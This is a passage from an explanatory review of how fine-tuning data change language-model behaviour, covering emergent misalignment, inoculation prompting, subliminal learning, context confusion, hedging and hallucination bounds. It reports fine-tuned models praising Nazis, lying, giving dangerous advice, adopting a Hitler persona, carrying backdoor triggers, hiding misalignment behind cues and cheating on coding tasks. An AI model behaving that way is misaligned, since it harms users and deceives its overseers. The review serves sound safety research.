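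A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training involve different tasks. Predicting documents about a charter rewards a model for knowing what such documents say. Fine-tuning on assignments rewards it for naming the right crew, however it does so. If the cheapest crew is always right, or is right in the few cases that distinguish the motives, fine-tuning can strengthen the tendency to pick the cheapest crew without changing what the model predicts about the charter. Slocum and colleagues' models did use many of their implanted facts in new tasks, but no later training had rewarded them for acting as if those facts were false. Questions about values would not have distinguished the two GLM models, so a developer who wants to know whether a model acts on its specification has to give it tasks in which following the specification means giving something up.

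## How narrow fine-tuning data change behaviour elsewhere

In the dispatcher experiment, conflicting examples made up 2 per cent of the data and changed how a model chose crews, the task they showed. A small fine-tuning set can also change behaviour on subjects it never mentions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on programs with hidden security flaws. The examples fit a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (act maliciously). If both rules predict the training answers equally well, what the model learns depends on which rule training can reach more easily from the existing weights.

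### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

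How often it did so depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 pre-registered ones. The rate on the eight selected questions rose to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect.

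Bayes' rule can help explain the classroom control. Suppose that, when nobody asks for flaws, a malicious assistant writes flawed code half the time and a careful one 1 per cent of the time. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both assistants might supply it 90 per cent of the time, so the example leaves the odds unchanged.

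The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every subject caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of prompts on other subjects.

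Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. But in their experiments, rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks increased deception without causing broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

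### Why the broad change wins

To follow the narrow rule, a model has to behave badly on one subject and keep behaving well on all the others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared this solution with the broad one, behaving badly in general, on measures of efficiency and stability and found the broad one much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how large the weight changes are at each point in training. No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour on other subjects at a similar training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other training methods might still find a narrow solution.

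The broad solution may be easy to learn because pretraining has already built most of it. Fiction and web pages contain many malicious characters, and a model has to represent them in some way to predict what they say. Fine-tuning could strengthen that representation instead of building a separate rule for code. Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment.

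In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. The search turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This indicates what the features represent, but only pretraining a model without such stories could show that the stories are the cause.

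Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant processed the same text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in its activations lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment does not isolate what makes misalignment spread to other subjects. The classroom control also did not work in this smaller model, which gave misaligned answers at least as often after training on insecure code that users had requested as after training on insecure code they had not requested.

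Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models tended to answer a prompt more harmfully the closer its activations were to the average for the fine-tuning prompts. They measured this distance in each model before fine-tuning, for 822 user prompts. Its average rank correlation with harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer in each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, and the paper rejects the idea that the fine-tuned model simply acquires an evil persona.

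The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and converted other datasets in similar ways. This cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also found no single direction responsible for misalignment in all models. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

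These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model from good to evil, but they don't rule out a weaker persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens several existing patterns of bad behaviour and each appears more or less strongly depending on how similar the prompt is to the training data. Some of the effect may also come from fine-tuning weakening the effects of safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found that even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

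### Misalignment that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues used 200 good examples to suppress emergent misalignment completely on their tests, which made it seem easy to reverse. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length. When answer lengths were matched, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

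Adding good data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When they added a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent for that model and 22 per cent for one trained on only 20 per cent insecure code.

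The helpful conversations contradict a rule of always being malicious, but they fit a rule of being malicious only when the prompt looks like code. That rule still extends beyond programming, because the questions were about other subjects. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, lowered the rate of malicious answers with the coding prompt to 0.4 per cent.

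The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

### Good behaviour in the wrong place

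A careful reviewer could have found and removed most of the harmful examples in these experiments. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) produced harmful behaviour using only examples that were appropriate in their own setting. In the privacy experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 answers that recommended keeping or sharing things like research data and open-source code. When they then asked the models about personal data, such as the information a mobile app collects from its users, the models often recommended keeping or sharing that too.

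The researchers call this context confusion. They created two similar datasets, one about choosing farm animals by sex and one about dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs. The corresponding tests were about equality between people and about human safety. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
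|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
| Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The harm appeared mostly on the matching test. No fine-tuned model exceeded 2 per cent on the usual questions for emergent misalignment, so a general safety test would probably have missed the problem.

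A language model wrote each test question to resemble a training question, which makes transfer more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Rewording the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the training data lowered the rates, but they stayed well above those of the original models. The effect also appeared with 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, that asked the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more likely than models trained on 391 random examples to answer unfairly when asked which group of job applicants to avoid.

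Bakman and colleagues found that the original models represented the training and test questions in similar ways, so fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. The models still learned the training answers, though somewhat less well. Li and colleagues' distance measure also links the spread of a behaviour to similarity inside the original model.

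The team tried to prevent the privacy failures by adding two kinds of training data. General safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original data by four to one. Adding 50 good answers about the privacy of personal data reduced the failure rates to those of the original models. Those 50 were the only examples showing that personal data call for different treatment. But they came from the same collection as the test questions, so they may have worked better than a developer's own examples would.

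Good answers can also be placed in the prompt when the model is in use, which removed nearly all of the confusion about privacy. A general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed effects. Both successful remedies require a developer to know which setting is at risk. Looking for bad answers in the training data won't reveal this, just as checking that answers are correct won't reveal the side effects of teaching a model unfamiliar facts.

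### Accounting for bad behaviour in the prompt

Sometimes a developer wants to teach a model one behaviour from examples that also contain an unwanted one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They leave the answers unchanged and remove the instruction when the model is in use.

In a simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded each training example, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it kept the Spanish but not the capitals.

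This probably works because the instruction reduces the loss on Spanish before training starts. Suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer's first word a probability of 1/1,000. The loss on that word is about ten bits, and training can reduce it by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.95, the loss is 0.07 bits, and training does little to change how often the model uses Spanish. The instruction doesn't help the model predict the capitals, so the model still has to learn them. Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" labels also separated behaviours by context, but those were new tokens whose meaning the model had to learn.

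Tan and colleagues supported this explanation by changing what the model had learned beforehand. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its prompt contained "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching experiment with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, an instruction stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the error did not. Instructions like these also weakened a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even when they referred to the trigger only as "an unusual token".

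However, a model trained with inoculation can still show the behaviour when given a different cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A more extreme case used a dataset designed to make a model adopt the persona of Hitler whenever a prompt asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers in that format. Inoculating it during training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly always removed the behaviour in tests without a system prompt. With the same instruction in testing, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected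 characters" often brought the persona back, although results varied widely between training runs.

The classroom control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but an average of 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. The note had hardly any effect on GPT-4o models.

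Results from commercial training are more encouraging. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent by using inoculation during reinforcement learning, and has begun to use the method in training Claude. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, whereas the researchers' main experiments used answers from other sources. To test whether this difference matters, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the training instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the trivia answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Anthropic's figures come from tests without the training instruction, so they do not measure how often that instruction would bring the misalignment back.

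Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing during training. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that another model had written after reasoning in writing. Including the reasoning lowered misalignment under the training instruction from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Keeping only the final answers and the empty reasoning markers still lowered it to 6.3 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the reasoning text.

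### Traits that leave no visible sign

Inoculation requires a developer to know what behaviour to describe. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs show no sign of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced. A "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trains only on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats with the teacher's enthusiasm.

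A likely explanation is that the instruction changes the teacher's activations in a way that affects all its outputs, including, very slightly, its choice of numbers. If the student has nearly the same weights, learning to imitate those choices can produce a similar change in its own activations, which then shows up in its answers about animals. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) supports the idea that the signal is widely spread. Its students learned to match only a random selection of the values in a biased teacher's internal state. Those that matched 500 or more values showed nearly as much bias as the teacher, but the bias largely disappeared when students matched only one. Random numbers and gibberish also transferred the bias better than medical text did.

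This explanation depends on the two models being alike, and Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student had different base models. Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was usually absent when they trained all the weights without restriction, but strong when they used LoRA or explicit penalties. More training data also strengthened it.

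Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions. A student that cannot fit every small irregularity in the numbers separately may do better by copying the one change that produced them all. The hidden trait resembles the broad rule in emergent misalignment in that a single general change accounts for many examples.

LoRA is not always necessary, though. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) creates the teacher's bias by altering its activations instead of giving it an instruction. This method transferred biases more reliably, including preferences for whole phrases, without LoRA or the kind of optimiser that had seemed essential in earlier work. Transfer from a teacher given an ordinary instruction remains unreliable across traits and models.

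Developers who select data by content will find subliminal learning harder to deal with than insecure code or context confusion. A classifier can detect many security flaws, and a reviewer who thinks of app users might see the risk in advice about sharing data, but neither would detect a preference for cats in a list of numbers. The developers would need to know which model wrote the data and what instructions or training that model had received. They would need the same information about the synthetic documents and demonstrations they use to teach good behaviour. Zhang and colleagues included the human chemistry answers in their study partly to avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation can block subliminal transfer, but developers would first have to suspect the trait.

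## What hedged text teaches about uncertainty

A developer who wants a model to admit doubt could increase the share of training documents that contain hedges, which are phrases such as "perhaps" or "the evidence is mixed". Next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting hedges where writers used them, so the model would learn to use hedges, but it might not learn to use them when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

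### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

The case for expecting little from hedged text has three premises:

1. A writer's hedge depends on the writer's evidence. A historian writes "probably" because the surviving records are incomplete.
2. A model's uncertainty depends on what it has absorbed. In the experiments with invented biographies, this varied with the frequency of each fact, the size of the model and the rest of the mixture.
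3. Next-token prediction rewards the model for matching the writer's hedges, whatever the model itself has absorbed.

If these premises are true, hedged text teaches a model which topics and genres people hedge in. It teaches the model where its own answers are unreliable only to the extent that they are unreliable in those same topics and genres.

A language model's hedge sometimes describes the state of scholarship rather than a gap in what the model has learned. Suppose someone asks whether a single poet composed the *Iliad*. Scholars disagree, and their books are full of "perhaps" and "probably". A large model has trained on a lot of text about this debate, so if it answers that nobody knows for certain, it is almost certainly right.

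Now suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a little-known person whose obituary appeared once in the training text. The family knew the date, so the obituary gives it without a hedge, as most sentences about birthdays do. The model has probably not retained the date, but the text has not trained it to express doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

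A model trained on hedged text could learn to hedge where people hedge, or to hedge where it is likely to be wrong. Both rules often fit the same text. The obituary is one of the examples that distinguish them, and it favours the first rule. More text by careful writers will contain more examples like it, so evidence for the second rule has to come from elsewhere, such as labels built from the model's own errors.

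The two rules often agree. Writers hedge about events that left few records, and a model will also have read little about those events. People on forums say they don't know the answers to obscure questions, and obscure facts are rare in training text. A model could therefore learn to hedge about obscure subjects, and this would often be appropriate. But because its hedging would depend on the type of question, it would hedge about an obscure person whose details it had learned and answer confidently about a famous person whose details it had missed. Hedges might also teach a model how far to rely on a claim, much as tags taught Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models which definitions to discount, but the model would still be learning about the writer's reliability rather than its own.

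### Hedges in different kinds of text

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge not only when they are uncertain but also to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Hedges are also vague. In earlier studies, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42 per cent.

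Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges, expressions of certainty and percentages in several kinds of text, including news articles, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers from arXiv. The most common phrases differed by genre. For example, "100 per cent" was especially common in news articles, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain, while "50 per cent" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

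They then asked six commercial models questions from a range of academic subjects and ranked the phrases in the answers by frequency. They compared this ranking with the ones from the text collections using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.33 and 0.53 for phrases and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. This is weak evidence that the models copied the hedging in such text, because the researchers could not check whether the models had trained on these collections, and because words such as "might" and "think" are common in most English.

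A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers asked the models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. When a model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Without a role, most models used only one of these or neither. How well expressed confidence matched correctness also varied greatly by role.

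The models had learned the same facts whatever role they played, so the social setting must have changed how they expressed doubt. A model that had learned where people hedge would do this, though post-training could also have contributed.

Later training stages may work against hedging. In three of four public instruction datasets, Ulmer and colleagues found more expressions of certainty than hedges, although many of the phrases were ambiguous. They also cite a study in which reward models, which score answers during preference training, scored plain statements higher than those with expressions of certainty and gave hedged statements negative scores. A developer who selects hedged text for pretraining could therefore lose much of its effect in post-training.

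### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday may spread its probability almost evenly over 365 dates, giving each about 0.3 per cent. It may also give the words "was probably born" almost no probability, because sentences about birthdays rarely contain them. Its token probabilities then accurately reflect that it hasn't learned the date, but the sentence it generates gives one date without a hedge.

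Calibration can therefore refer to a model's token probabilities or to its verbalised uncertainty, which is the confidence it states in words or numbers. Either is calibrated if it matches how often the model's answers are right, so that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time.

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities. If a model gives a group of strings too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down lowers the loss, so training tends to correct the error. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration is harder to assess in free text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model can state one fact in many ways. The probability of a particular sentence is therefore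 not the model's confidence in the fact.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared several measures of confidence on the same questions. They converted hedges into numbers with a small model trained on people's ratings of hedged phrases. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on two sets of factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

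| Source of confidence | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: separation | PopQA: calibration error | PopQA: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges in ordinary answers | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Hedges after a request to hedge when unsure | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

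On SimpleQA, the model's ordinary hedges did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but its token probabilities did. The model therefore had information about its likely errors that did not affect its wording. The token probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they were more useful for ranking answers than for estimating how often they were right. Results varied by model. The ordinary hedges of GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, had a separation of 0.76 on SimpleQA but only 0.57 on PopQA.

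These scores may be unfair because they are based on what people mean by hedges. A model could give "perhaps" an unusual but consistent meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each model the same question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of its other answers that did not contradict that sentence. They defined a phrase's meaning for a model as the model's average confidence across all the sentences containing that phrase.

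These meanings were fairly stable within a dataset, where the average error in predicting a model's confidence from its phrases was 0.08 to 0.16. When the researchers applied the meanings from one dataset to another, the error rose for every model, to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different phrases also had similar meanings, since the standard deviation of their average confidence within a dataset was typically less than 30 per cent of the mean.

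Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, then, whether a sentence is hedged is a more consistent sign of confidence than which hedge it uses. Agreement between answers is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

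### What fine-tuning keeps of a model's confidence

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretraining mixture has a lasting effect on confidence, meaning the average probability a model gives to the answer it chooses. The study therefore concerns token probabilities, not hedges. They pretrained models with 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures, which combined three collections of web text with code and reference material in different proportions. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data.

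For each of 20 benchmarks, they measured how strongly results after pretraining correlated with results after fine-tuning across the nine mixtures. A high correlation means that the mixtures that scored highest before fine-tuning also tended to score highest afterwards. The average correlation for accuracy rose from about 0.5 in the smaller models to 0.6 in the larger ones, while the correlation for confidence fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. Fine-tuning therefore preserved less of the mixture's effect on confidence in the larger models. With only nine mixtures, the correlation for any single benchmark is very uncertain.

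The study also correlated accuracy with confidence across the benchmarks in each subject group. The correlation was about 0.8 for science (which had only four benchmarks), −0.1 for common sense, and −0.2 for tests of word and sentence meaning. Fine-tuning changed this pattern only slightly. Fan and colleagues conclude that models tend to be more confident when they are wrong about common sense, but the correlation doesn't support this because it compares average scores on whole benchmarks, not individual answers.

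Choosing careful, educational text did not reliably improve the match between confidence and accuracy. Fan and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages that Gu and colleagues also used, with a general web collection. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the educational text raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5.0 points, but the correlation between accuracy and confidence fell from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger models, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the correlation rose by 0.16. A developer who chose text because it improved this correlation in a small model could therefore get the opposite effect in a larger one. None of the study's nine data mixtures was selected for hedging, so it doesn't test that kind of selection directly.

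### A lower bound on invented facts

Calibrated token probabilities do not prevent a model from inventing facts, and they can even require it. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a pretrained model must produce one. In a simple setting, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

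Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Miscalibration is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a million documents each state one fact, with 200,000 facts appearing once and 80,000 appearing ten times each. M is the share of documents whose fact appears only once, which is 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2. It is not the share of distinct facts that appear once, which is 71 per cent. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore hallucinate in at least 19 per cent of its statements. If its miscalibration is 0.15, that minimum falls to about 4 per cent.

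The proof uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates how much a sample has missed. If 20 per cent of the documents in a large sample state facts found nowhere else in it, about 20 per cent of new documents will state facts that were not in the sample. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements absent from the sample. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so it will generate falsehoods about 20 per cent of the time. This limit would apply even if the model had memorised every fact that appears only once, because those facts only indicate how many others are missing.

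The formula gives no useful limit for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, which is larger than M in the example. Kalai and colleagues proved a version that works for birthdays and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers:

error rate ≥ S − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

S is the share of the N training examples whose question receives an actual answer exactly once. W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration. With S at 0.2, W at 364 and 100 million training examples, the lower limit on a calibrated model's error rate is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 per cent. Some calibrated models provably have an error rate no more than slightly above S, so the limit cannot be much higher.

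This version, the mathematical counterpart of the argument about writers' hedges, applies even if the training text contains many "I don't know" answers. It assumes that each question has a fixed probability that a writer will answer it rather than say "I don't know". A model that matches the text abstains as often as the writers did, and if it has not seen the answer, it guesses the rest of the time. Adding "I don't know" examples can lower the error rate by making the model abstain more often, but it does not make the model abstain where its own knowledge is missing.

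### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that training documents are independent samples from an unchanging source and that each contains at most one fact. They also assume that all the facts are true, so removing false statements from the data cannot remove the limit. Finally, they assume that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and, in the simplest version, that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true.

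That last assumption restricts the result to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. The bound also predicts few errors about facts that usually appear more than once, such as the titles of published papers. Models do invent such titles, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason. Real models can fall far short of the ideal learner in the proof. Gu and colleagues' small models, for example, failed to learn biographies after about 3,000 exposures to each.

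The formula is a poor predictor of a particular model's exact error rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried treating the bound as an equation and estimating how much each term contributed. They found that the estimates varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they used the bound only to describe the general relationship.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

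OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, so neither proof means that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of ordinary text. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text, and post-training can change those probabilities.

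Pretraining alone does not teach a model to abstain, because abstaining raises its loss on text that gives an answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 8.5 bits when the text gives a date. If it moves half of that probability to "I don't know", its loss rises to 9.5 bits. Obituaries give dates, so training on them pushes the model back towards guessing.

Post-training has no such requirement, yet models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining,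 and the tenth, WildBench, might score an abstention below an answer containing some false statements.

They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is nine points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it should abstain. At 95 per cent, the score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5, so it should answer. They want developers to add these targets to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

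The arithmetic is sound, but it establishes only an incentive. The 2025 paper contains no experiment in which changing the grading changed a model's behaviour. The argument also depends on how strongly developers select models for benchmark scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version published in *Nature*, repeats the argument. The reward models that penalised hedges suggest another cause. If people prefer confident answers, preference training will favour such answers however benchmarks are scored.

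Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that retraining models to admit ignorance can make them overly cautious. Their method instead uses the model's confidence in each answer, adjusted by a measure of how much the model's knowledge shaped it, to decide whether to give that answer. The method provides statistical guarantees on how often the system answers and how likely its answers are to be correct. In their experiments, 75 per cent of the answers it gave were correct.

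## Fine-tuning a model to report its own uncertainty

A model can learn the limits of its knowledge from its own mistakes, but not from hedges written by people. A developer can ask the model thousands of questions, check the answers, and fine-tune it to express doubt about the kinds of question it got wrong. The training data then include cases that hedged text leaves out, such as an obscure person's birthday.

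### Labels from a model's own answers

Most methods of this kind have four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model.
2. Measure how often the answers are right, or how often they agree with one another.
3. Convert the result into a phrase or a number.
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and answers with these labels.

Suppose a model answers a question about a film's director ten times and names the right person six times. A label based on accuracy would be "60 per cent", or a phrase such as "likely". A label based on agreement would be the share of the other nine answers that match a given answer. Each correct answer matches five of the other nine, so its agreement is 5/9, or 56 per cent. Each of the four wrong answers has an agreement of zero if they all name different people, and 3/9, or 33 per cent, if they all name the same person.

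Agreement labels don't require the developer to know the right answer, but they miss any mistake that the model makes every time.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If six are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent. These errors matter less in a large training set, because they partly cancel out across similar questions.

The right label also depends on the model. A larger model might name the director correctly every time, and a smaller one might never get it right. The statement "It is likely that she directed the film" would then match the original model's knowledge but be too cautious for the larger model and overconfident for the smaller one. A developer who reuses a dataset made from another model's answers may therefore train a model to misreport its own uncertainty, even if every fact in the dataset is true.

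### Expected calibration error

To check whether stated confidence matches accuracy, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

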